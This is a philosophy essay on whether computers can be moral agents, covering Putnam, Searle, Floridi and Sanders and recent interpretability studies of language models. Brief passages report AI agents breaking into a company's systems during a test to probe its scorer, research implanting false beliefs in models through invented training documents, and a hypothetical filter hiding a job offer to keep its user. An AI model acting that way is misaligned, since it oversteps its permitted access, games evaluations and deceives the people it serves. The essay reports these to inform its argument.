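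Jay Rosenberg, a philosopher who thought rational machines were possible, made a similar demand. One of his examples was ELIZA, a program that imitates a psychotherapist by turning key words from a client's statements into questions. A human therapist asks a question for a reason, such as helping the client, but ELIZA cannot care about the client or anything else. Rosenberg also had doubts about Clever Hans, a horse that could supposedly count, because nobody knew what a horse would use arithmetic for. He took signing chimpanzees more seriously, since they signed about bananas, tickling and car rides. He wrote that computers do not "yet" have needs or interests, which leaves room for a discovery that Ziff had ruled out.

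### Putnam's robot

Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, imagined a robot named Oscar with the same psychology as a human being. Oscar has electronic switches instead of neurons, but the same laws connect his states to one another, to what he perceives and to what he does. Putnam asked whether Oscar would be conscious and thought none of the usual arguments settled the matter.

One argument is that Oscar is like a gramophone record, since people who laugh at his joke are really enjoying his programmer's wit. Putnam replied that a robot could start out as helpless as a baby and learn from the people who brought it up. Its programmer would then have invented a system that could one day make jokes, but not the jokes themselves. Another argument is that a robot has no character of its own because someone could always reprogram it. Putnam answered that a surgeon might turn a criminal into a good citizen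 by operating on his brain. If the man could still learn and change, perhaps even back into a criminal, the surgeon would not have created a monster.

A third argument is that a robot's so-called psychological states are only physical states, while those of human beings are not. Putnam called this question-begging, since that is what the two sides disagree about. Johnson risks begging the same question when she treats talk of a computer's mental states as a metaphor.

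Putnam also imagined robots who discuss the question among themselves. Whenever something looks red to one of them, a switch called flip-flop 72 is on. The robot can report the colour without knowing that it has any switches, just as an ancient Greek could report it without knowing how nerves work. If being able to know about the colour without knowing about the mechanism proves that human sensations are not physical states, it proves the same about the robots' states.

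He thought all three arguments had a further fault. They rely on robots being artefacts whose makers planned their behaviour. But people could discover that they too are artefacts, and that superintelligent creators had anticipated everything they ever said. If the arguments were sound, this discovery would prove that people had never been conscious.

Ziff suggested a different argument to Putnam in conversation. If a flower in someone's garden turned out to contain gears and tiny furnaces, its owner would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Ziff concluded that structure decides whether a thing is alive, and that only living things are conscious. Putnam replied that people naturally give structure more weight when judging plants, which do very little, than when judging something that walks and talks. People can also imagine a robot falling in love, whereas they cannot imagine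 a married bachelor, so saying that the robot Oscar is alive may be false but is not a contradiction.

Putnam was also unconvinced by the arguments that Oscar must be conscious. He concluded that the question calls for a decision rather than a discovery. Until people decide whether to treat robots like Oscar as members of their linguistic community, it is neither true nor false that Oscar is conscious. Putnam preferred to accept them, because he thought that rejecting a being for having hard body parts was as silly as rejecting a person for the colour of their skin. A commentary printed with his paper called him "too ready to give robots the vote".

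If Putnam is right, and the same goes for beliefs and intentions, Johnson's factual premise is not yet true of a robot like Oscar. And if people accepted that a robot had a mind only when they already counted it as a moral agent, its lack of a mind could not be evidence that it was not a moral agent.

But Putnam stipulates that Oscar's psychology matches a human being's, so there is nothing left to find out about it. We don't know that any actual computer's psychology matches ours. Researchers can investigate whether a particular computer has states that work as beliefs do, even if we must still decide afterwards whether to count it as conscious.

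### The Chinese Room and derived intentionality

John Searle's Chinese Room, from his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs", is probably the best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside think he is fluent, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle held that a computer is in the same position, since it too handles symbols only by their form.

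Critics answered that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outside the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. A critic can respond that the man is now running a second system that understands Chinese although he does not, much as one computer can run two programs. The example alone probably cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether there is anything besides the man that could understand Chinese.

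The Chinese Room argument is not about morality, so it could give Johnson independent support. It also does not exclude machines by definition, since Searle accepted that people might build a machine that thinks if it had causal powers like those of a brain. His verdict on a computer could therefore change with a discovery about its physical workings, but not about its program.

Johnson's idea that computers have only derived intentionality leads to a similar conclusion. Powers accepts this idea for what a computer displays, such as the warning "Kernel panic!", but not for the internal states that cause its behaviour. He borrows an example from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who described a self-driving vehicle that forms symbols for features of the landscape and steers by them. If everyone forgot how to read maps, a paper map would be useless, but the vehicle would still use its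 symbols to stay on the road.

But doing this kind of work cannot be enough for having beliefs, because the metal strip in a thermostat also works whether or not anyone understands what it indicates. Powers cites a higher standard from the philosopher John Haugeland, who held that a thing has intentionality of its own only if it can think about such matters as its own thoughts, other people's thoughts, or the difference between truth and error. A vehicle that mistook a shadow for a ditch, noticed the error and corrected its map would at least come closer to meeting that standard than a thermostat does. Researchers could test a machine for such abilities.

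One objection is that any such states would belong to the programmers, not the computer. In reply, Powers compares programmers to parents, who give a child its DNA and many of its instructions. The child still develops reasons of its own, and Powers expects learning and experience to have a similar effect on future computers. The comparison shows that a state can belong to a being even if other people helped cause that state. But it does not show that computers acquire such states, because a child also has hungers and sensations, and nobody has shown that a computer has anything like them.

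Powers does not require the states to be conscious. He gives a book as an example of something that has contents without consciousness. This is a poor example because, by his own distinction, a book's meaning is external, and the computer needs internal states. Semler's examples of beliefs that people do not feel are better evidence.

### Whether a designed machine could be free

Even if a computer had beliefs and desires, Johnson could still deny that it was free. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, which he says does not depend on the absence of mental states.

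Courtenage begins with companies, which many philosophers consider morally responsible. A company can weigh its options, pursue goals and have policies about what counts as harm. An intelligent machine can have counterparts to all of these, so at first sight it should be responsible too. He denies this because he thinks designing a machine is like secretly manipulating a person.

In his example, X wants Y to make Z suffer. If X only stands ready to block any other course of action, Y may still do what he really wants and can be responsible for it. But suppose X secretly alters Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of sparing Z. Y still acts on his own beliefs and desires, but he is not responsible because X put them there. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this "covert nonconstraining control". Courtenage argues that a designer likewise determines what a machine wants and how it chooses, without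 the machine being aware of it.

On his view, the argument does not apply to companies, because they have human members whose wills the founders did not design, while machines have no such members. Choosing at random does not free a machine from its designer, because a person who rolls a die has decided to rely on it, whereas the designer makes that decision for the machine. Being able to rewrite its own code does not free it either, since it would judge its design by standards that came from that design.

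Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä also argued in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that even a robot with all the capacities of a moral agent would lack autonomy because of its history.

We can test these arguments on human beings. Suppose a surgeon secretly operates on Maria, a generous woman, and she wakes up caring only about money. The next morning she empties her mother's bank account. It seems unfair to blame her, because the surgeon destroyed the values she had and gave her no chance to resist. But a new machine has no earlier values for its designers to destroy, so Maria's case is not a close match for the machine's.

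Leo is a better comparison. Scientists altered him as an embryo so he would grow up to care about money more than anything else. He went to school, made friends and heard what other people thought of greed. At forty, he emptied his mother's bank account. Many people would blame him, since he had years to think about what he wanted and could have changed. Others would excuse him because somebody else chose his starting point. They would have to explain why that matters, since children who get a greedy temperament by chance don't choose it either.

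Courtenage's point about rewriting code has the same problem. When a boy first questions his upbringing, he also has to use standards that came from his genes and his upbringing. If that ruled out responsibility, nobody would be responsible for anything.

To explain why companies are responsible, Courtenage says that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total. This would make Maria fully responsible if the surgeon had left a few of her old values in place, which seems harsh. It would also make the case against machines depend on how much their designers control. Courtenage comes close to accepting this at the end of his paper, where he takes up the philosopher Garnett's idea that people can be free enough to be responsible if others' influence stays below some threshold. A robot that had only the general goal of making people happy, and had to learn for itself what that involved, might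 qualify. Courtenage does not say where the threshold lies, and admits that he does not know how anyone could verify such claims.

Leo says that a design without any control is impossible by definition, but he does not exclude machines by definition. People could find out how much of a machine's conduct its designers settled in advance. He suggests that they should also ask whether the machine can question what it wants and change as a result. Neither question requires looking for the non-deterministic freedom that Johnson describes.

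### Whether anyone could verify a computer's mental states

Tollon thinks it is a mistake to require internal mental states for moral agency, because nobody can verify them. We cannot see what a friend believes by looking at her brain. We have to infer it from what she says and does, and by analogy with ourselves. Requiring verified mental states would therefore exclude human beings, whom any acceptable account has to include.

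The obvious reply is that Johnson requires an agent to have mental states, not that anyone can verify them. What makes something true is different from how people find out about it. A mushroom is poisonous because of the chemicals in it, and was just as poisonous before anyone could test for them. Likewise, other people's beliefs can be part of what makes them moral agents, even if nobody ever observes those beliefs directly.

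People can reasonably think that others have minds without being certain of it, because people have similar brains and a common ancestry, and grow up in similar ways. A computer shares none of this, so the case for its having a mind depends more on its behaviour. Behaviour is also weaker evidence when a program has learned from human writing. The program may produce the sentence "I meant to help" only because people often write such things. Johnson could therefore hold that the evidence is good for people and poor for computers without applying a double standard.

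If nobody can detect a computer's mental states, Johnson cannot rule them out, just as she cannot rule out a freedom that nobody can detect. Tollon uses the other-minds objection against the mental-state condition, but it does more to weaken Johnson's factual premise that computers have no mental states.

Powers uses the same objection more modestly, to show that nobody needs to look inside a computer for its reasons. Suppose scientists scan the brain of a man who has been behaving oddly and show him the brain states that produced this behaviour. They still have not told him his reasons, which consist of beliefs, desires and plans. Similarly, an engineer who finds only circuits inside a computer has not shown that it lacks reasons. But Powers still requires that the computer really have intentional states and that these states cause its behaviour.

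Tollon says that internal states have some role in deciding what is a moral agent, and he allows that an agent must have "apparent" ones of the right kind. A machine that faked these states well enough would meet this requirement but not Powers's, so the two accounts could differ on whether it is a moral agent even if everyone agreed about how it behaved.

### Looking inside language models

Researchers can now record the patterns of activity inside a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, while it produces an answer. They can also alter those patterns to see whether the answer changes. This lets them test whether an internal state causes behaviour, as Johnson and Powers require.

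Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied something like belief by trying to implant false statements in language models. One method was to train a model on invented documents written as if the statement were true. They tested whether the model used the statement to answer questions several logical steps away, whether it maintained the statement when challenged, and whether its internal patterns resembled those for facts it had already learned. Training on documents often succeeded on all three tests, but was less successful with statements that contradicted basic facts about the world. Putting the statement in the model's instructions did not implant it deeply. A model can therefore repeat a claim without having a belief-like state about it, and researchers can sometimes tell when this happens.

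Some evidence also points to states that resemble intentions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Anthropic, examined how one of the company's models wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active inside it, and it ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the line ended with "habit" instead. The pattern therefore helped cause what the model wrote, including several words leading up to the rhyme. However, patterns for two possible endings were active at once, so the state may have been more like considering a word than settling on one.

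Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could report on such states. He put an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually said that the word was an accident. But if he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activity, it tended to accept the word as intentional. So its report depended partly on its internal states, not only on the text of the conversation. The ability was unreliable, and in a related test the best model detected an inserted pattern only about 20 per cent of the time.

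These experiments make it harder to dismiss all talk of a computer's beliefs or intentions as metaphor, but they do not prove that such talk is literally true. A functionalist could count the states as simple beliefs or intentions if they played enough of the right roles. Searle would say they are only part of a more complicated rulebook. None of the three experiments shows that anything matters to a model, which is what Rosenberg wanted to know about ELIZA. A model that plans a rhyme may simply be doing what its user asked.

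Investigators already explain what AI systems do by citing motives. METR, an organisation that evaluates such systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents, which had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test, seemed primarily motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked. This explanation could be a convenient summary of what the agents did, as when someone says that water is trying to get into a cellar. It would be closer to the literal truth if the agents had internal states that represented the scorer as something to investigate, and if altering those states would have changed what they did. Researchers could look for such states without first deciding whether the agents were to blame.

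## Putting the functional account through the same test

If Johnson cannot rule out computers just by choosing a definition of moral agency, her opponents cannot include them that way either. Floridi and Sanders give the best-known functional account in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They propose a "mind-less morality", in which something can be a moral agent without mental states, free will or responsibility. They acknowledge that the main drawback is a larger class of moral agents, which will include artificial ones.

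### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders think nobody can tell whether something is an agent without deciding which of its features to look at. They call the chosen set of features a level of abstraction. Each feature is an "observable", a variable together with a statement of what it stands for, such as a number that gives a car's speed.

In *Artificial Agents and Their Moral Nature*, a later version of the theory, Floridi (2021) imagines three people discussing what is probably a car. Anne, who might buy it, mentions its alarm and single previous owner. Ben, who likes repairing things, talks about the engine and the paint. Carole, an economist, talks about running costs and market value. All three descriptions can be true, but nobody could learn from Carole's that the car has new paint.

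Floridi starts with a level at which an agent is anything that produces an effect on its surroundings. An earthquake would then be an agent, which he finds unacceptable, so he adds observables that show whether a system has three properties:

- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without an immediate stimulus from outside.
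- **Adaptability:** the system's experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

Autonomy here is much weaker than the freedom Johnson has in mind. A pendulum has it, since it keeps swinging without another push.

Whether something has all three properties can depend on the level. Floridi's example is Menace, a device that Donald Michie described in 1961 for playing noughts and crosses. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in the game, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move. If Menace loses, the operator throws away the beads it played. After a draw he puts each bead back with one more of the same colour, and after a win he puts each back with three more. After enough games, Menace never loses.

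Someone who watches a single game cannot see Menace learn, so at that level it is interactive and autonomous but not adaptive. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve, so at that level it is also adaptive, and therefore an agent. But someone who can also see the beads and read the operator's instructions finds only a fixed procedure for moving beads. At that level Menace is not adaptive, so it is not an agent, although the matchboxes are the same in all three cases.

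### From agents to moral agents

On this account, an agent is a moral agent if it is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil, whether or not it intends them. Floridi and Sanders separately use a threshold to determine whether it is a good or a bad moral agent. Someone chooses a formula that turns the observables into a number, then sets a limit. The agent is morally good as long as the number stays within that limit. Floridi accepts that people must use their own ethical judgement to set the limit.

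Floridi also separates accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for any good or evil of which it is the source. It is also responsible, and so deserves praise or blame, only if it had the right intentional states. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite trying to avoid both, and Floridi considers him accountable but not responsible. "Accountable" here does not mean answerable. Floridi thinks it would be ridiculous to blame a machine, and suggests modifying, disconnecting or deleting a harmful one.

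Comparing a rock, a mail filter and a secretary shows how the functional account works. Floridi judges a rock as it would appear in thirty seconds of video, where it doesn't respond to anything, change by itself or learn. That means it is not an agent, and so not a moral agent, even if it later falls on a hiker.

A mail filter that learns its user's preferences does have all three properties at a level that shows the messages going in and coming out but hides the program. It can also do harm, for instance by deleting a job offer, so it is a moral agent. Suppose its user will tolerate mistakes with up to 2 per cent of messages. In March the filter misfiles 3 messages out of 200, or 1.5 per cent, and is morally good. In April it misfiles 7 out of 200, or 3.5 per cent, and is morally bad.

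Suppose a secretary sorts the same messages by hand and hides the job offer because she does not want her boss to leave. At a level that shows only the messages, she has done what the filter did. On Floridi's account, both are moral agents and both are accountable for the lost offer. To explain why only she deserves blame, Floridi has to mention what she knew and wanted. His account therefore still needs mental states, but to determine responsibility rather than moral agency.

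### Applying the four questions

The four questions for detecting circularity apply to the functional account as well as to Johnson's. The functional account does not use its conclusion as a premise, since "this filter learns from experience" and "this filter is a moral agent" are different claims.

The functional account is not circular either, provided that "good" and "evil" can be defined without reference to moral agents. Floridi's theory defines them this way. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) explain in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* that he thinks everything that exists, including stones and data, has value as information, and that destroying or damaging it is a kind of evil. A reader who finds this hard to believe can instead define evil as harm to moral patients.

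The functional account does not count every machine as a moral agent by definition. If an engineer discovered that a supposedly adaptive filter only checked messages against a fixed list of banned words, the filter would not qualify. But no discovery about a machine's mind could change whether it qualifies. If someone proved that computers cannot have beliefs, Floridi and Sanders would not have to withdraw anything, because their definition settles that part of the dispute with Johnson in advance.

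It is harder to say whether an undecided reader would have reason to accept the chosen level. Floridi imagines two carers, H and W, who both respond to a hospital patient's condition, make flexible decisions, and learn from treatments that fail. H kills the patient, and W cures her. One is a human and the other a machine. Floridi says anyone who cannot tell which is which should agree that machines can be moral agents.

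But the reader cannot tell H and W apart only because the level leaves out whatever would distinguish them. Someone who knows only the weights of a bag of salt and a bag of sugar may be unable to tell them apart, but that doesn't make salt a substitute for sugar. Comparing H and W therefore does not show whether beliefs matter to moral agency.

Floridi expects opponents to say that something is missing, such as goals or freedom. He replies that machines can have goals too, and that the machines in question are free in the sense that they are non-deterministic and could have acted differently. By his own account, however, a system will often appear non-deterministic because the chosen level leaves out the facts that determine what it does. Freedom of this kind would depend partly on the observer's ignorance, and it is hard to see why that should matter morally.

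Floridi also gives several reasons for choosing his level of abstraction. It includes human beings and excludes earthquakes, but so does a level that lists beliefs and intentions. It uses only what people can observe, because nobody can look into another mind. But Floridi needs intentional states to decide who is responsible, and if people can identify them well enough for that, they can also identify them well enough to decide what is a moral agent. He points out that most users cannot read their software's code, so a level that leaves out the code suits them. That explains why a program looks like an agent to its users, but the engineers who wrote it may see something different.

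Floridi's best reason is practical. Many people contribute to a piece of software, often using components of uncertain origin, and the software may cause harm that is not clearly any individual's fault. He wants to identify the source of an evil without finding a culprit. This reason applies equally to companies, so it doesn't depend on a wish to admit machines. He also mentions parents, who judge what a young child does before she is old enough to be responsible for it.

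The practical reason does not quite support Floridi's three properties, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, poor testing and a bad interface all contributed, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person. This is the kind of case Floridi has in mind, but the machine did not learn from experience, so it would not be an agent on his account.

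### Johnson and Miller on choosing a level

Johnson and the computer scientist Keith Miller replied to Floridi and Sanders in *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008). According to Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, Johnson and Miller argue that morality already belongs to a particular level of abstraction, with its own concepts and standards. They think it begs the question to claim that moving to another level is enough to extend moral concepts to more things. Floridi and Sanders would need an independent reason to prefer their level.

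Floridi denies that all levels are equally good. He says that people can rank descriptions by how informative, coherent or explanatory they are. This is a fair answer to the charge that the choice of level is arbitrary, but how informative a description is depends on what someone wants to know. A level that shows only messages is excellent for finding out where the job offer went but useless for deciding whether the secretary deserves blame.

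Johnson and Miller also need to defend their claim that morality has a level of its own. If they relied only on the fact that people have always applied moral concepts to human beings, they would beg the question against Floridi. The arguments from excuses and ill will would serve them better, because those arguments explain why beliefs and intentions matter.

Johnson and Miller see the debate as a struggle over what independently operating computers should mean to people, not as an inquiry into what such computers truly are. They recommend describing computers in ways that keep them connected to the people who make and use them. Treating the issue as mainly a matter of choice does not fit well with Johnson's 2006 claim that computers can never be moral agents, because people could later choose to regard computers differently.

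### What the designer can see

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use Floridi and Sanders's method against them. They compare the user's view of a program with the designer's, and suppose that a table of rules controls the program. If the program cannot modify its table, the designer can see how it differs from a human being. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. If the program can modify the whole table, it might satisfy Floridi and Sanders's conditions, but Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argue that the designer still has strong moral responsibility.

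A functionalist can accept this last point. Calling a filter accountable does not excuse the person who designed it, and Floridi himself says that people who create artificial agents are responsible for what they create.

A functionalist might answer the argument about unmodifiable tables by supposing that scientists could describe a human brain completely. The person might then seem to follow fixed rules, just as Menace does to someone who can see the beads. If she would still be a moral agent, the designer's view cannot by itself rule out a machine. Grodzinsky and her colleagues could reply that nobody wrote the rules in a person's brain. But their argument would then depend on the machine's origin, and the case of Leo, whom scientists altered as an embryo, suggests that origin alone does not settle who is responsible.

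### The assessment from Tehran

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, philosophers at the University of Tehran, defend a standard account of moral agency close to Johnson's. They object that Floridi's three properties describe behaviour and not action. For example, a program that selects job applicants may change people's lives without understanding justice or harm.

They also accuse Floridi of moving from "this is a moral agent at a certain level" to "this really is a moral agent". A self-driving car may look like a decision-maker at some level, but describing it that way does not give it a mind.

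Floridi could reply that he makes no such move, since he thinks nothing is an agent apart from some level of abstraction. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) call their position "epistemological", meaning that the levels belong to our knowledge of things. But then Floridi should specify a level when he concludes that the class of moral agents includes machines. He can say only that some machines are moral agents for certain purposes, and Johnson has little reason to deny that.

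Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri anticipate the objection that they are clinging to a human-centred tradition. They answer that the standard account excludes many human beings too, including babies and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease. This is good evidence that the account does not simply favour one species.

They also say that its requirement of mental states comes from analysing what an action is. This would not persuade Floridi, who uses "action" more broadly and would ask why the narrower sense should matter in ethics. They also offer little evidence that the program for selecting applicants understands nothing. They say that it only processes information by predetermined algorithms, but Floridi would dispute this description of a program that learns. Their argument needs support at the same point as Johnson's factual premise.

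They suggest that machines can have a moral role without moral agency. A car that prompts its driver to fasten his seat belt has such a role, and so does a program that removes racial discrimination from lending. This idea is much like Johnson's category of moral entities, and it gives Floridi a way to discuss the harm machines do without calling them moral agents.

### Dogs, tentacles and immune systems

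The functional account also applies to a surprising range of living things. Floridi counts search-and-rescue dogs as moral agents because they save lives, although it is only a game to them. Tollon accepts a less appealing consequence, that a police dog that attacks an innocent person could count as a moral agent. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that even an octopus's tentacles have the three properties.

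The human immune system also seems to have the features that the functional account requires of a moral agent. It responds to germs, goes on changing when no germ is present, and learns from past infections. If a man's immune system overreacts to a peanut and kills him, then on the functional account it is a moral agent that has done something evil.

None of these examples is a machine, so they do not rely on a prejudice against computers. Someone who objected to the account only because it counts computers as moral agents would be begging the question, and Floridi suspects some of his opponents of doing so.

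A functionalist can reply that these verdicts are harmless, because calling the police dog a moral agent only means that it learns and can cause harm, and nobody proposes to put it on trial. The police might retrain the dog, keep it in a kennel or have a vet put it down, much as Floridi would modify, disconnect or delete a machine. But they could do all this if they regarded it only as a dangerous dog. Calling it a moral agent adds that the harm matters morally, which they already knew from the victim's injuries.

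### Whether the disagreement is about machines

Tollon cannot rely on the reply that the verdicts are harmless, because he makes the stronger claim that a machine may one day be morally responsible for something no human is responsible for, whether or not anyone can punish the machine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions for responsibility that most philosophers accept. The person must have helped cause the outcome, must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and must have acted freely. Being the source of a harm satisfies only the first condition. The police dog caused the injuries, but it did not know that the man was innocent.

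To fill a responsibility gap with a machine, Tollon would therefore have to show that the machine knew what it was doing, or explain why it didn't need to. The "apparent" internal states he requires would not be enough, since a machine could fake them. His disagreement with Johnson is partly about what machines can know and whether they can act freely.

Floridi and Johnson disagree much less about machines than about what "moral agent" should mean. Both can accept that the mail filter learns, that it lost the job offer, that it does not deserve blame, and that somebody should fix it. Floridi calls it a moral agent and Johnson calls it a moral entity, and no further test on the filter could show whose definition is right.

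The choice of words could still have consequences. Johnson fears that calling machines moral agents will draw attention away from the people behind them. Floridi thinks that reserving the term for humans encourages people to look for a culprit when there may not be one. Researchers could test both claims, for instance by asking mock jurors to assign blame after reading different descriptions of the same accident, but the results would not show whether the machine was a moral agent.

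Suppose a later mail filter seemed to understand what a job offer was, and hid one to keep its user from leaving. Johnson would deny that it understood or intended anything, while Powers would allow that it might. Floridi would call it a moral agent either way. But before deciding whether it was responsible, he would have to find out whether it had the right intentional states, and he and Johnson might then disagree about the machine itself.

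## Building a criterion that leaves the answer open, and trying it on cases

Johnson's and Floridi's accounts both settle part of the dispute about machines before anyone has examined one. A criterion that leaves more for the examination to decide can be built in six steps:

1. Say what the concept is for.
2. Work out which conditions that purpose requires.
3. Word them without mentioning humans, machines, materials or origins.
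4. Decide what counts as evidence, by one standard for people and machines.
5. Try the conditions on cases that nobody disputes.
6. Say in advance which findings would make a machine pass or fail.

The order matters, because someone who starts with the machine can adjust every step until it gives the answer she wanted.

### Choosing a purpose

People use the concept of moral agency to decide whom to blame and whom to trust with duties. Suppose a hospital is considering letting a program choose which patients get beds. The managers want to know whether it will notice what matters morally and act on it. If a patient later dies waiting for a bed, her family will want to know who is to blame. The program might be reliable enough for the managers even if the family couldn't sensibly blame it, whereas a careless doctor deserves blame but shouldn't be trusted to assign beds.

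Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, makes the purpose part of the definition. He defines moral agents by their abilities, what those abilities enable them to do, and which responses to those actions are appropriate. If the response is only a negative attitude towards someone who acts out of ill will, he thinks the agent needs little more than desires about what goes on in other minds, such as wanting somebody to suffer. If others also expect the agent to justify and improve her conduct, she must be able to guide it by moral reasons. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, similarly distinguishes beings whose actions can be wrong from beings that can be responsible for what they do.

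A badly chosen purpose for the concept of moral agency can decide in advance whether machines qualify. If the concept exists to stop the people behind machines from escaping blame, no machine will qualify, however much it understands. If it exists to fill responsibility gaps, there will be pressure to count machines as moral agents. It is also a mistake to change purposes halfway, for instance by showing that a program was the source of a harm and concluding that it deserves blame. Deciding whom to blame is the purpose closest to Johnson's concerns.

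### Deriving the conditions

The next question is what would make blame unfair or pointless. It is unfair to blame a nurse who could not have known that a vial held poison, so a moral agent must be able to find out what its conduct does to others. Blame also tells someone that the harm was a reason not to act as they did, and there is little point in telling this to a being that cannot treat anything as a reason. And it is unfair to blame a man for what he did when a drug had taken away his self-control. These cases suggest that a moral agent must be able to:

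- learn how its conduct affects others
- treat those effects as reasons for or against what it does
- act differently because of those reasons.

The main danger is adding features that merely accompany moral agency in human beings. Semler describes three ways of doing this. One is to treat something that helps people be moral agents, such as reflecting on their own thoughts, as something every moral agent needs. Another is to confuse moral agency with things that usually go with it, such as moral emotions. The last is to assume there is only one way to be a moral agent.

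We can test a proposed condition by imagining someone who lacks only that feature and asking whether blaming them would still make sense. For example, a man who never thinks about his own thoughts can still deserve blame for stealing from his sister. Nailer examines several conditions from the literature, including knowing what one is doing, endorsing one's actions, and controlling them. He argues that these conditions seem convincing because people are thinking of responses more demanding than a simple attitude of blame. But anyone who cares whether blame is fair will probably want to keep the control condition, since the drugged man is excused because he lacks control.

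### Leaving out humans, machines and origins

"Having two eyes" would be a bad condition, as Semler points out, because eyes have nothing to do with being a moral agent. "Being human" is just as bad unless someone can explain what difference it makes. Few philosophers would write either into a definition, but phrases such as "humanlike beliefs" or "real decisions and not mere programming" can have the same effect. The remedy is to replace the phrase with the reason for including it. If the trouble with programmed beings is that they cannot question their aims, the condition should be the ability to question one's aims. People can then ask whether a machine meets it, and whether Leo does.

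Conditions can also be biased in favour of machines. A spreadsheet of road accidents meets the condition "processes information about harm", which has no obvious connection with blame.

Semler imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ who speaks English and deals easily with people, although scientists do not yet understand how TJ works inside. She asks whether TJ's status would change if the brain turned out to be made of gummy worms, or if there were shrunken humans inside a tiny control room. The gummy worms should make no difference unless they prevented TJ from doing something a moral agent must be able to do. The tiny humans might matter, because the decisions would then seem to be theirs and not TJ's.

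An opponent may object that these precautions are useless. Adult humans are the only moral agents everybody agrees on, so any list of conditions must come from studying them and will favour whatever resembles them.

A definition of moral agency need not mention humans, even though the search for one has to start with them. The word "volcano" comes from Vulcano, an island near Sicily. Someone who knew only that island could ask what made it erupt and decide that a volcano is an opening through which molten rock reaches the surface. This definition doesn't mention the island, and it leaves open whether there are volcanoes on Mars, where astronomers have since found some.

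The objection is right, though, that human cases cannot show what would happen to blame if the capacity for conscious experience alone were missing. People discover which features matter by comparing cases that differ. Human beings differ in what they know, what they understand and how well they control themselves, which is why accidents and sleepwalking are so informative. But every human being whom anyone has blamed was capable of conscious experience. Someone who builds a criterion from human cases should therefore neither list consciousness as a condition just because it was always present nor claim to have shown that it is unnecessary.

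### Evidence, easy cases and predictions

Semler requires every condition to be testable in some way, even if nobody has yet designed a good test. She admits that if moral agency depends on something unobservable, no method, including hers, can show whether an unfamiliar being has it.

Using one standard means asking, for both people and machines, whether concern for the victim explains an apology better than the alternatives do. A two-year-old may say "sorry" only because his mother told him to, and a program only because its training text was full of apologies. One way to test this is to look at a situation where the explanations predict different behaviour, such as one where nobody has prompted an apology. It would be unfair to demand a kind of proof from machines that nobody could give for a person, or to accept polished answers from a machine that a teacher would suspect a pupil of memorising.

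The next step is to test the conditions on easy cases. An adult who knowingly cheats a friend has to pass, while a newborn baby and a falling rock have to fail. An immune system that kills a man through an allergic reaction to peanuts should also fail, and it does, because it cannot treat his death as a reason to stop. If a criterion gives the wrong answer, the conditions have to be rethought, because adding "except for immune systems" only hides the fault. A disputed case cannot serve as a test, so nobody should reject a criterion just because it includes or excludes computers.

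Finally, whoever proposes the criterion should say what would count as passing. A test might ask a program to free space on a shared computer, where the quickest way is to delete a stranger's folder. In some trials the folder holds the only copies of her late father's photographs, and in others it holds duplicates. Testers also vary how they describe the folder, whether the instructions mention other people's files, and whether anybody seems to be checking.

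The program does well if it spares the photographs and deletes the duplicates no matter how the testers describe the files, and if it deletes both sets of files when the testers suppress its internal representation of the woman's loss. It does badly if the loss never affects its behavior, or does so only when the instructions mention other people's files. A single failure proves little, because people who are moral agents often ignore good reasons.

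The test is worthless if no result could change anyone's mind. A critic who calls every success "only simulation" has settled the question by definition, and so has an enthusiast who says after every failure that the program has its own morality.

### Asking how to treat machines instead

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, would avoid most of this work. They think writers on machines use many different concepts of moral agency, often without explaining them, and so disagree less than they suppose. They propose that philosophers stop asking what moral agency requires and whether machines have it, and ask instead how far people ought to include machines in practices that normally involve moral agents, such as holding one another responsible. Philosophers could discuss this without using the term "moral agent".

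Sven Nyholm suggests that machines could share agency and responsibility with the people they work with, and John Sullins compares such machines to dogs bred and trained for particular jobs. For very advanced machines, Behdadi and Munthe prefer a comparison with children, whom adults treat as more responsible as they grow up.

Their proposal has the advantage of letting people settle practical matters without knowing whether a program is a moral agent. The hospital could require its program to give reasons for each decision, forbid it to decide alone, and pay compensation for its mistakes.

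But deciding whom to include in the practice of blame still depends on what different beings can do. Some writers would hold machines responsible whenever doing so had good social effects. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether people should then hold infants responsible on the same grounds. Most parents would think this unfair even if it were useful, because an infant lacks the capacity to understand what it has done. Behdadi and Munthe accept that capacities can feature in the debate they recommend.

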